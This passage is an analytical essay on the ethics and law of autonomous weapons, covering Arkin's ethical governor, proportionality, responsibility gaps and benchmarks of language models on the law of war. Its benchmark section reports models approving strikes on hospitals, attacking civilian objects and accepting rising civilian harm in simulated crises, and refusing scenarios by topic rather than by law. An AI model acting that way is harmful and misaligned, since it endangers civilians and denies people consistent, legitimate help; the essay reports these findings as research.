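People or other software therefore have to give the governor nearly everything that matters: who the men are, who is in the house, how far each weapon's blast reaches, which rules apply, how important the target is and where "low" ends. The governor cannot judge whether the officer's rating is sensible or whether the rules of engagement are lawful. It can reliably stop an attack that breaks a rule it has been given, provided the facts it receives are right. Arkin's design rests on what he called a major assumption, that machines will one day be able to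 tell combatants from civilians accurately.

### Whom the machine may attack

Arkin told Robohub that the logic in such systems does not have to be deep, because in many cases the material is so explicit. A programmer can write the ban on attacking hospitals, for example, in one line that anyone can check. The governor's rule about surrender is almost as short: if a target has surrendered or is wounded, treat it as a non-combatant and tell friendly troops to take a prisoner. Applying that rule is harder, because it requires establishing that somebody has surrendered.

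A man who puts down his rifle may be surrendering, or he may be clearing a jam. Wounds are also hard to interpret, because the law protects fighters whose wounds have put them out of action, but a man with a bandaged arm who keeps shooting is still a lawful target. From above, someone lying still in a ditch could be dying, hiding or taking aim.

Whether a farmer with a rifle may be attacked depends on what he is doing with it. If he carries it to keep wolves away from his sheep, he is a civilian and nobody may attack him. If he is on his way to carry out an ambush, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and has lost that protection. His clothes, rifle and walk may be the same in both cases. If he later goes home and takes no further part, he regains his protection, so a label that was correct may be wrong a few hours later.

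Neither cameras nor soldiers can see intentions directly. Soldiers infer them from how people behave and from local customs, for example that guests at a wedding may fire into the air. A machine could learn some of this too, and Arkin suggests that a drone could manoeuvre to become more certain about a doubtful target. The objection that machines can't judge intentions therefore depends on the limits of the technology, but overcoming those limits would be much harder than teaching a machine to recognise shapes.

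Sometimes the machine would also have to reconcile two rules. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) gives an example from counterinsurgency. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent. Rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be helping the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. An unmarked van full of casualties falls outside the wording of the protection but within its purpose. To decide what to do about the van, a soldier has to understand why both rules exist.

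Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, also shows that the wording of a rule may not reveal what it forbids. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibit killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally taken this to ban assassination, but the rule doesn't use that word, so a programmer who encoded only the text would miss the ban.

### Weighing civilian lives against military advantage

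Proportionality would remain difficult to judge even if the drone had perfect information. Suppose it is certain that the six men are fighters and that the missile would kill 0.4 civilians on average. Somebody still has to decide whether that harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The advantage depends on the army's plans as well as the number of fighters killed. If the six men are guarding a bridge that the army has to cross tonight, killing them may save many soldiers. Killing them may achieve almost nothing if the army decided this morning to cross somewhere else, even though the drone's sensors would show the same six men.

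Arkin's table gets around this by setting how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a given military advantage. But people have to choose those values in advance, and the governor only calculates with them. The values in his prototype were hypothetical.

The law's wording doesn't give a rate either. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to take "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman points out that what this rule demands depends entirely on the word "reasonable". A strict reading would prevent many attacks, and a loose one hardly any.

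Defenders of autonomy can fairly reply that no human has a formula for proportionality, and the law does not require one. Lawyers ask whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, would have expected the harm to be excessive. This standard allows more than one answer, and experienced officers disagree about difficult cases. If a machine's decisions stayed within the range that reasonable commanders would accept, the lack of a formula would not justify disqualifying the machine while still allowing humans to decide.

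This reply succeeds, and it suggests a way to test machines. Researchers could give a machine and many experienced officers the same cases, and count how often the machine approves an attack that nearly all the officers reject. The test would work for clear cases but would not settle those on which officers disagree. In those cases, some officers are strict and others lax, whereas drones with the same table all apply the same exchange rate.

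MacIntosh (2016) sees this uniformity as an advantage, arguing that the values behind the rule of law call for automating how people apply it. He distinguishes two conceptions of law, one of which treats it as a set of unambiguous rules that are uncontroversial in every application. The ban on attacking hospitals comes fairly close to that description, but proportionality is contestable, so automating it would mean applying one opinion consistently.

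An army could leave the judgement to a person by having a commander decide, before each mission, how much civilian harm a target would justify. The drone's governor would then enforce that limit. This is probably the best use for the governor, but the limit may be wrong if the commander's facts are wrong or out of date. If the army abandons its plan to cross a bridge while the drone is out of radio contact, nobody can lower the limit for a target whose value depended on the crossing.

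### The argument that moral judgement cannot be written as rules

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned difficulties like these into an in-principle objection. Strawser had earlier argued for using unmanned weapons to protect soldiers. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a critical essay on their work, sets out the core of the argument:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could write it down as a complete list of rules.
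2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

The conclusion that armies should not use autonomous weapons also requires the premise that whoever decides to kill in war must be capable of moral judgement. The three philosophers take this premise from just war theory.

They mostly defend the second premise. They cite John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will sometimes seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in such principles usually accept that applying them takes judgement. John Stuart Mill, who thought that everyone should promote happiness, wrote that no rule of conduct can be written so that it never needs exceptions.

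For example, engineers might forbid a drone to fire whenever a child is within 50 metres of the target. This rule could stop the drone from firing at a gunman who is shooting into a playground. The engineers could add an exception for attacks that prevent worse harm to children, but they would then have to define "worse" and decide how likely it must be that the gunman will keep shooting before the drone may fire.

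The philosophers base their claim that machines need such a list partly on the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence. He argued that computers must follow discrete instructions, which could never reproduce the tacit, intuitive knowledge behind human decisions.

Purves and his colleagues say that their argument, if correct, applies to every future machine. The essay replies that both of their main claims rest on very uncertain assumptions, and that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to turn out false. These objections make the argument a weak basis for a permanent ban, though they do not refute it.

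A machine without moral judgement might also do less wrong than a soldier who has it. Purves and his colleagues distinguish *empirical* mistakes, such as taking a farmer for a fighter, from *moral* mistakes, such as weighing the facts badly despite knowing them all, and *practical* mistakes, such as firing too late. They concede that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. In the essay's example, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with none does so 5% of the time. People living near the targets would have good reason to prefer the machine. The philosophers' main answer is a separate argument that whoever kills must also act for the right reasons.

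### Models that learn from examples

The first premise has held up least well. The 2015 essay already pointed out that a machine could infer principles from many sample cases without a programmer stating them. Language models have since made this familiar. They can tell a sincere apology from a sarcastic one, for example, although nobody wrote down rules for doing so.

Developers can also train a model to follow written principles, as Anthropic does with a method called Constitutional AI. The principles are in ordinary language, and the model has to interpret a word like "harmful" in situations that nobody considered when writing them, so they differ from the list of rules that McDowell thought impossible. His argument therefore doesn't apply to either kind of model if exercising moral judgement just means reaching the right verdicts. It may still apply if moral judgement also requires consciousness,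 as some philosophers think.

Trained models are harder to check than the governor. The governor protects cemeteries with a written constraint that blocks an attack if the software has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. An inspector can read the constraint and prove that the governor will never approve an attack when both conditions are true. A trained model contains no such constraint, so the inspector has to test it and hope that the tests covered the cases that matter.

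Schieman thinks this is a serious defect in a weapon. A machine that learned only from examples of lawful conduct would learn, at best, something close to the rule that attacking civilians on purpose is always illegal. He argues that a ban without exceptions is morally very different from one that holds only other things being equal, and trained models are too opaque for anyone to be confident which one a model has learned. He accepts that everyone might still be better off if such machines did comply.

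Schieman is right about what an inspector can know, but the governor has a milder form of the same problem because it depends on recognition software, which in a modern drone is also a trained model. An inspector can prove that the governor will protect anything labelled as a hospital, but not that the software will label every hospital correctly.

Engineers could combine a trained model that proposes attacks with fixed rules that block the plainly illegal ones. The rules would give firm protection in cases simple enough to write down. The army would still depend on the model to judge surrender, intent and proportionality, and showing that violations are rare would take thousands of trials, as it does for other rare failures.

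### Scoring a weapon's ethics

DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts to find out whether such testing is possible, under a programme called ASIMOV. Its researchers are developing ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. They are not building weapons. T. J. Klausutis, who manages the programme, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

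Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a two-phase, 24-month programme and compares its intended measurements to Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used scale of how developed a technology is. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the benchmarks will cover "military operational values", and a key part of these is following the commander's intent. This could conflict with the other values, since a weapon that perfectly followed an unlawful intention would be acting unethically.

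One of the seven approaches comes from Arkin himself and researchers at Penn State and Lockheed Martin. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues start with the claim that a weapon acts ethically and divide it into smaller claims until observations can support each one. They then propose to run the weapon through many simulated variants of a mission, such as the convoy beside the hospital, and give it a readiness level. Level 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and level 1 means it meets a minimum legal standard set by a military lawyer. Higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that minimum, and letters mark extra abilities, such as reducing civilian harm further than the law requires.

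The score would be more informative than a pass or fail because it would apply to a particular weapon in a particular kind of mission. But the lawyer who sets the minimum score makes the same judgement as the officer who fills in the governor's table. The law also has no unit for measuring excess, so it is unclear what "20% better than lawful" would mean. The proposal reports no scores for any weapon.

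### Language models and the law of war

Researchers have published test scores for language models, and the easiest of these tests measures knowledge of the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions, with three options each, based on American military rules. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4% across the test's categories, and the weakest one listed averaged 81.1%.

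In one sample question, an attack on an important target will probably kill 15 civilians, and the model must identify the main constraint. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without knowing whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Some other questions have nothing to do with fighting, such as one about how quickly an ethics official must answer a request about a general's financial disclosure. A model that scores 95% can therefore recognise the rules but may not be able to apply them.

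Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closer to testing whether models can apply the law. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models what to do. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, complying with the law in 92.0% of the situations where a legal constraint applied. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5%. Three models small enough to run on a portable computer scored between 31.0% and 38.5%.

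Even 92% is low for decisions about killing. If an operation involved ten such situations and the errors were independent, the best model would avoid violations in all ten only about 43% of the time. Disproportionate force made up 38% of violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. Models that identified more of the legal constraints also complied more often, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to failing to identify a constraint rather than disregarding it. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

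Some models declined to answer, but their refusals did not reflect the law. All three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. A weapon that holds fire in uncertain cases could be valuable, but these models seem to have refused because of the topic.

The scores depend on the judgement of three experts in military law, who turned proportionality into a checklist based on past cases. An answer counts as compliant if it agrees with their checklist. Three language models graded the answers, and all three were also among the nine models tested. The checklist limits how much a grader could favour its own answers, but human graders would be more convincing. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and newer models may do better.

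Models may also behave differently when they have to deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models act for countries in 90 simulated crises lasting several turns. All three attacked civilian objects. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation and LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average casualty score of their attacks rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall doesn't claim that these results predict how models adapted for military use would behave, and the three models are now well behind the best ones. The rise over time is still worth checking for in newer models, since a test with one decision per scenario could not detect it.

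In all of these tests, the model is given the situation in words. If a scenario mentions a hospital, the model doesn't have to identify the building from a blurred image. Performance dropped sharply when Li and colleagues removed or contradicted parts of the scenarios, and a drone over a real village would often have worse information than that.

The prospects are worse still when jamming limits a drone to its onboard software, because the models small enough to carry complied less than 40% of the time. When Li and colleagues compressed these models to save memory, the weakest model's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. Even then, the small models usually took longer than the five seconds allowed for an urgent decision. Arkin's governor needs far less computing power and could run on the drone, but it would determine how many civilians to risk by looking up a number that an officer entered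 before take-off.

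## Whether a machine's decision to kill is wrong even when it is accurate

Suppose engineers solve all of these problems. Their weapon recognises surrender, weighs civilian harm as sensibly as an experienced officer, and makes no more mistakes than the best human would. Some philosophers and lawyers would still object to letting it choose whom to kill. Some think a machine has no proper reasons for killing. Others think attackers owe every victim a human judgement, that somebody should always be able to hold fire, or that sending a machine shows contempt for the enemy. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

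### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argued in 2015 that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules, had a second argument that would apply even if somebody could. As James Simpson (2024) summarises it in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, it would be wrong to use machines in war even if their moral decisions were as good as a human's, because they could not act for the right reasons. Simpson thinks the argument is unsound. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

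1. Killing in war is wrong unless the killer does it for the right reasons, for example because the target is taking part in an attack on a town.
2. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. They therefore cannot kill for the right reasons, so it is wrong to let them kill.

The idea that a soldier's reasons matter is old. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins trace it to Christian writers on just war, who cared about the state of a soldier's will as well as his actions.

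To support this claim, the 2015 paper describes a soldier who is indifferent to morality. He feels nothing for the people he kills, but he obeys every rule and never shoots a civilian. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war, even though he behaves exactly as a conscientious soldier would. If the trouble is that he has no moral reasons for killing, a machine has the same defect. The three philosophers accept that armies can't screen out every such soldier, but they think adopting autonomous weapons would be more like a policy of recruiting them in large numbers.

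Unease about a soldier who cares nothing for other people may instead reflect the danger he would pose in real life, where he might stop obeying rules once nobody is watching. Comparing him with a conscientious soldier isolates his motives only if he is certain never to break a rule, and people's reactions to someone so unlike any real soldier are weak evidence. A family living near the fighting would have little reason to prefer a conscientious soldier with exactly the same record.

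Machines also can't kill for the *wrong* reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that this makes them preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons. If reasons were all that mattered, only ideal soldiers would be better than machines. This conclusion depends on how much worse it is to kill for a bad reason than for no reason. If ordinary soldiers carry out 100 lawful killings, 80 for the right reasons and 20 out of hatred, and a machine carries out the same 100 for no reason, the machine does better only if killing out of hatred is more than five times as bad as killing for no reason. Skerker and his colleagues, two of whom made the original argument, concede that its success depends on why most soldiers kill.

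The reasons of the people who deploy an autonomous weapon may be enough to answer the objection that the machine has none of its own. An artillery shell doesn't need reasons, because the gunner has them. Similarly, a commander might launch an autonomous weapon because enemy soldiers are attacking a town. That is a good reason not only to launch the weapon but also to kill each attacker it correctly identifies, even though the commander doesn't know that any particular attacker exists. It doesn't cover decisions the commander never considered, such as whether to risk a bystander's life. The objection is therefore weak when the weapon has a narrow task, but it gets stronger as the weapon's discretion widens.

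The argument also has an odd consequence for mines. A mine that could tell soldiers from children would choose its victims without having reasons, whereas an ordinary mine makes no choice. The three philosophers accept that the more discriminating mine faces a moral objection that the ordinary one does not, although they think the lives it spared might outweigh this. It seems more sensible to doubt the objection than to accept that it counts against a mine that spares children.

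Future machines might have reasons of some kind. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them, but this argument applies poorly to models that learn from examples. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls for military robots that interpret and respond to human blame, and a machine that changed its conduct when people blamed it would, in one sense, be responding to reasons. Skerker and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. A machine with no projects of its own and no sense that it could die might behave exactly like a responsible person and still not understand why a life matters.

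### A human judgement before death

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the UN Human Rights Council on lethal autonomous robots. He asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. The question rests on the belief that a human being must make the decision to use lethal force and accept responsibility for each life lost. Machines can't do that because they have no moral sense and cannot die.

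Campaigners usually base this argument on dignity. WILPF's *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014) argues that machines would have the power to take life without being able to understand or respect its value, and Human Rights Watch regards dignity as the principle underlying all human rights. Unlike the previous argument, which was about the killer's motives, this one is about what attackers owe their victims. A soldier who thinks hard about whether a man has to die, and then shoots him out of spite, has given him a human judgement without acting for the right reasons.

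The philosopher Peter Asaro put the argument in legal terms in 2012. As Heyns summarises it, the law of war implicitly requires a human to decide to use lethal force, so any death that results from a machine's decision is arbitrary. But a decision is normally arbitrary when it lacks good grounds, and if a machine attacked only lawful targets, on the same grounds each time, its decisions would not be arbitrary in that sense. If "arbitrary" just means that no human decided, calling these deaths arbitrary repeats the conclusion without supporting it.

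Armies already kill people without judging each one individually. An artillery crew may fire at a map reference 20 kilometres away without seeing who is there. A bomber crew may know that a building is an enemy headquarters but not whether someone inside is a general or a cook. If attackers owed each victim a separate judgement, these attacks would be wrong too, a conclusion that few opponents of autonomous weapons accept.

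Defenders of the argument from dignity can reply that with artillery, somebody has at least decided to attack the people in a particular place at a particular moment, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks whoever fits a profile. But this is a difference of degree. Suppose a commander watches an enemy platoon enter a wood and sends an autonomous weapon to search that wood for five minutes. The commander knows at least as much about the people who will die as an artillery crew knows about the people it shells. If the weapon instead roams a province for a month, nobody has judged anything about its victims except that people of their kind may be attacked. So if the argument from dignity rules out autonomous weapons that search a small area for a short time, it also rules out a lot of ordinary artillery fire.

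Mines fit the argument better, because whoever lays one may have no idea who will step on it, possibly decades later. Heyns writes that machines' lack of morality and mortality was among the reasons for banning landmines. But he also links the ban to mines' indiscriminate harm to civilians, and the treaty's scope suggests that this harm mattered more. The treaty bans mines designed to be set off by people but not those designed to be set off by vehicles, which also kill without anyone's judgement.

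In reply to the dignity argument, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher says that victims gain nothing from having a human killer. A soldier who dies under shellfire never learns who fired or how carefully they thought about it, and knowing would not help him. This is a good answer to the claim that a human decision benefits the victim, but an act can wrong people without making them worse off. Heyns notes that legal systems avoid trying people in their absence, and a guilty man convicted without a hearing has a legitimate complaint even if the hearing would have changed nothing.

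The comparison with a trial helps the argument less than it seems to. Unlike a defendant, who can answer the charge, a soldier under shellfire has no way to address the gunner. A hearing is also valuable largely because it could change the outcome, and human judgement before a killing may be valuable for the same reason.

### The power not to shoot

In 2016 Alexander Leveringhaus argued that autonomous weapons remove human agency, including a soldier's power not to shoot. The law allows a soldier to kill an enemy who is bathing in a river but does not require it, so the soldier may decide to let him live. A machine that attacks everyone who meets its criteria never makes that decision. If the ability to choose not to kill is valuable, replacing soldiers with machines sacrifices something valuable even when every killing is lawful.

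A soldier who considers the bathing man's life before shooting him meets the requirement of the argument from dignity, because a human has made the judgement. For Leveringhaus, what matters is that the soldier could have chosen not to shoot.

Heyns makes the related point that human soldiers bring depravity to war but can also show grace and compassion. He worries that machines designed to meet the minimum standard could never rise above it. Rebera and Wood (2025) think the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that soldierly virtues still matter. A drone pilot can often see a target more clearly than an artillery crew can, so distance alone does not prevent the pilot from choosing to hold fire.

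A soldier who can choose to spare a lawful target can also choose to murder an unlawful one, which is why Arkin wanted to hand the decision to machines. Sparing the man in the river may also let him kill somebody the next day. And the people who launch an autonomous weapon could have decided not to. They can no longer hold fire once it is on its way, but neither can an artillery crew after firing a shell. The difference may only be that the autonomous weapon leaves a longer gap between the last human choice and the death.

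An army could also order its machines never to attack anyone who is bathing or asleep, and this might spare more enemies than occasional acts of mercy do. Someone who values mercy because it saves lives should welcome such a rule, so for them the objection depends on the rules the machines follow. The objection holds in principle only for those who think something would still be missing because nobody had chosen to spare that particular person.

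### Respect for the enemy

Robert Sparrow's objection, also from 2016, is that waging war justly requires an "interpersonal relationship" with the targets, in which the attacker acknowledges what makes it legitimate to attack them. Skerker and colleagues explain that he took this idea from Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay *War and Massacre*. If a machine picks the target, Sparrow thinks, nobody really decides whether that person should live or die, and the army is treating its enemies like vermin.

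Dignity, as Heyns describes it, requires a person to make the decision to kill. Respect requires that person to regard the enemy as a fellow human being. A bored officer who approves every name on a list makes the decision but shows little respect for the people on it.

Sparrow acknowledges a difficulty with this objection. If the machine is only a tool like a rifle, it is hard to see how it could break the relationship between the person who launches it and the person it kills. If it is independent enough for the killing to be its own act, it begins to look like a moral agent, which could itself acknowledge the enemy's humanity. The objection therefore holds only if a machine can be independent enough to come between two people without being able to have a relationship with either of them.

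Skerker and his colleagues also think that Nagel was mainly concerned with how an attack treats the people it hits. An army that bombs a city to demoralise the enemy's soldiers attacks them through their families. A machine that killed only combatants would meet Nagel's standard better than many human armies have. Sparrow answers that sparing civilians does not show respect for the people the weapon kills, and that some weapons are evil in themselves. But the standard examples of such weapons, like poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which an accurate machine could avoid.

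They still agree with Sparrow that a machine's inability to recognise anyone's humanity matters, but they explain why differently. On the traditional view that soldiers on both sides are permitted to fight, each soldier has in effect given up the right not to be killed by enemy soldiers, who have given up the same right in return. Only someone capable of having duties can take part in this arrangement, so nobody has given machines permission to kill. A commander also can't pass on his own permission to a machine, just as an accountant whose client lets him see her tax records can't send them to another firm without her consent. Long-range guns remain acceptable because a soldier chooses the target.

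However, the accountant may put the client's figures into a calculator without asking, so the comparison works only if an autonomous weapon is more like another firm than like a calculator. This raises Sparrow's difficulty again. The argument also relies on the traditional view of soldiers' permissions, which revisionists such as McMahan reject. Skerker and colleagues say the argument could still explain why people find these weapons repugnant even if the traditional view is wrong, though one of the three reports no greater aversion to being killed by a robot than by a terrorist.

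### Whether saving lives can outweigh the objections

An in-principle objection does not have to be absolute, because a large enough benefit might still outweigh it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser regard their own argument this way. Heyns's position is less clear. He says that if machine killing is inherently wrong, nothing else can justify it, however competent the machines are. But he leaves open whether it is inherently wrong, and he concludes that anyone who wants to deploy these weapons must justify specific uses, a requirement that would be pointless if he had already ruled out every use.

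Sparrow's claim that the weapons are evil in themselves suggests something close to an absolute ban. Leveringhaus's argument looks easier to outweigh, since it concerns the loss of something valuable, and people often give up one valuable thing for another. According to the Blog of the APA, any argument against autonomous weapons must outweigh the strong moral reasons in their favour, though an absolutist would deny that the two sides can be weighed against each other.

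Suppose an army must stop 100 enemy soldiers attacking a town, and all 100 will die whether it uses human crews or an autonomous weapon. The crews would also kill 12 civilians by mistake. If the autonomous weapon would kill 12 as well, it saves no civilians, so even a weak objection to letting a machine decide to kill is enough to favour the crews, as long as they are in no danger themselves.

If the machine would kill four civilians and the crews would kill 12, using the machine saves eight, but 100 soldiers die by a machine's decision. If the wrong this does to each soldier is a tenth as bad as a civilian's death, the 100 wrongs are equivalent to ten deaths. That is more than the eight the machine prevents, so the army should send the crews. If each wrong is only a twentieth as bad, the total is five and the army should use the machine. On an absolute view, the army should send the crews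 even if the machine would spare all 12 civilians.

It would be hard to justify the absolute view to those civilians. They would die so that a person, rather than a machine, could choose to kill soldiers who would die either way. Absolutists can point out that morality forbids other useful acts, such as torturing a prisoner to save lives. But refusing to torture spares the prisoner, while sending human crews does not save any of the soldiers.

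The objection is more plausible if saving enough lives can outweigh it, though nobody has shown how much weight to give it, and some philosophers reject adding up small wrongs to many people and comparing the total with a few deaths. If the objection has any weight, a machine would have to be more accurate than the best human by a large enough margin, or bring some other benefit, to make up for the wrong.

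### Targets with nobody inside

All of these objections concern killing people. When a Phalanx gun destroys an incoming missile or a machine shoots down an unmanned drone, there is no victim to whom anyone owes a judgement, respect or mercy. Someone who accepts every objection in this debate can therefore accept such weapons without contradiction.

But many military objects have people in or near them. A tank has a crew, and a Harpy that dives on a radar may kill the radar's operators. Even if the tank is the target, people will die because of a choice the machine made. The objections therefore cover more than the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people directly. They apply whenever an attack is likely to kill someone, but not to the destruction of an empty vehicle.

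### What people in nine countries think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured how many people share this kind of objection. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adult internet users for the study, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. To measure principled opposition, the survey asked people to rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

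Survey respondents also judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were, including a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

| Country | Principled opposition (1–7) | Autonomous defence system is appropriate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 5.82 | 4.65 |
| Germany | 5.79 | 4.15 |
| Spain | 5.77 | 4.87 |
| United Kingdom | 5.70 | 3.89 |
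| France | 5.57 | 4.42 |
| Finland | 5.57 | 4.22 |
| United States | 5.44 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.37 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.08 | 4.98 |

The midpoint of both scales is 4, so the average respondent in every country agreed with the objections. The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. Spanish respondents agreed strongly that such weapons are wrong, but gave the system an average rating of 4.87.

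The wording may explain part of this. The question described a defence system, which sounds more acceptable than a weapon that hunts people, and "enemy units" could mean drones or tanks. All three statements about principle also expressed opposition, so people who tend to agree with survey statements would have seemed strongly opposed.

Another explanation is that many people who say "never" are not absolutely opposed. Respondents one standard deviation more opposed in principle rated the autonomous system only about 0.17 points lower, while those one standard deviation more convinced of AI's benefits to society rated it about 0.74 points higher. If most of the opposition were absolute, the 0.17-point difference should be much larger.

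Jungherr and colleagues designed the three statements to capture moral objections that do not depend on results. But the statements didn't specify that the machine was accurate. Someone who fears that it would shoot children could agree with all three, and might change their mind if it proved safer than soldiers. The scores therefore probably also include objections that do depend on results.

The ratings of the weapon may be somewhat too favourable, because people more strongly opposed on principle were more likely to answer none of the six questions about military AI. In France, 28.5% said they could not assess any of them. The differences between countries are approximate, since people in different countries may use the scale differently.

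### Public conscience and the law

Public opinion has a formal place in this debate because of the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899 and is now in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under the clause, people in cases no treaty covers remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Heyns treats the clause as binding and reads it as prohibiting weapons that public conscience condemns. Lawyers disagree about whether it can ban a weapon by itself or only guides how they interpret other rules.

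A poll can't settle whether a weapon is wrong, since majorities have approved of terrible things. Sparrow cites negative public feeling to support his view that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. Skerker and colleagues reasonably answer that such data need critical assessment before anyone treats them as decisive. But a moral theory should still try to explain a widespread reaction, particularly if it persists after people have heard the arguments on both sides.

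Public opinion matters most to the argument about respect, because whether an act is disrespectful depends partly on how people understand it. Spitting at someone's feet is an insult because both people know it is one. If soldiers and their families widely saw death by machine as a sign of contempt, an army that knew this and used the machines anyway would be showing some contempt, whatever its intentions. The opinions of those the weapons might kill would matter most, but the survey did not cover Ukraine or Russia, where soldiers already face these drones.

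Public conscience presumably means something more settled than the average answer to a survey question. In the nine-country survey, people were uneasy about machines that kill without human control, but many of the same people would accept a particular weapon if its description sounded defensive. Researchers could test this better by telling half of the respondents that the machine kills fewer civilians than soldiers do, then asking everyone whether armies should be allowed to use it. If opposition were nearly the same in both halves, in several countries including some at war, the case against these weapons under the Martens clause would be much stronger.

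## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully

Even someone who accepts that a machine may choose whom to kill could ask who is responsible when it kills the wrong people. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible, and that armies therefore may not use such weapons. Simpson and Müller reject this argument but call it the most important one against killer robots.

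In this invented case, nobody is obviously to blame. An army sends a drone to patrol 20 kilometres of road for two hours and destroy mobile rocket launchers. The drone finds and attacks targets on its own. In 10,000 realistic trials, it attacked wrongly four times. The army's lawyers approved it for roads of this kind, and the commander checked that nobody had reported civilians there. The drone attacks a convoy of lorries and kills 30 refugees. Months later, engineers work out that the model mistook water drums, roped to the roofs and lit by a low sun, for launch tubes, an error nobody had foreseen.

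### What "responsible" can mean

People who ask who is responsible for the convoy could be asking about any of five things:

- *Moral blame.* Someone acted wrongly, and others may fairly resent it.
- *Criminal guilt.* Someone broke the criminal law with a guilty mind, and a court may punish them.
- *Civil liability.* A person or company owes the victims compensation.
- *State responsibility.* A state breached its international obligations and must make amends.
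- *The duty to explain.* Someone owes the victims' families a true account of what happened and why.

In ordinary life, a person can bear one kind of responsibility without the others. If a driver's heart stops without warning and his car hits a child, he is neither to blame nor guilty of a crime. His insurer may still have to pay, and if he survives, he owes the parents an account of what happened.

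### Sparrow's argument

The general idea of a responsibility gap comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which was not about weapons. Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and can control it. Usually the operator is responsible if the machine works as its manual describes, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this division. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that learns which ground is safe to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command this and the programmer made no mistake, because the rover was acting on what it had learned on Mars.

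Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, especially civilian deaths.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. Neither can the commander who sends it.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow supports the first premise partly by appeal to respect. He argues that the least an army owes the people it kills is that someone accepts responsibility for their deaths, and that their families are entitled to know who that is and what the reasons were. His practical reason is that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying who committed them. He accepts that accidents happen in every war and that sometimes nobody can answer for them, but he objects to weapons that by their nature typically leave nobody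 responsible.

He would blame the programmers if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army takes on the risk by using it. And if the weapon learns, it may do things the programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

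Commanders already bear responsibility for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts that the same rule might work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails once the weapon really chooses its targets, because the commander's orders then influence the choice without determining it.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that people can hold something responsible only if they can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move others to sympathy or remorse. A machine capable of such suffering would be a person. Sending it to war in place of a soldier would save nobody, since its death would matter as much as the soldier's.

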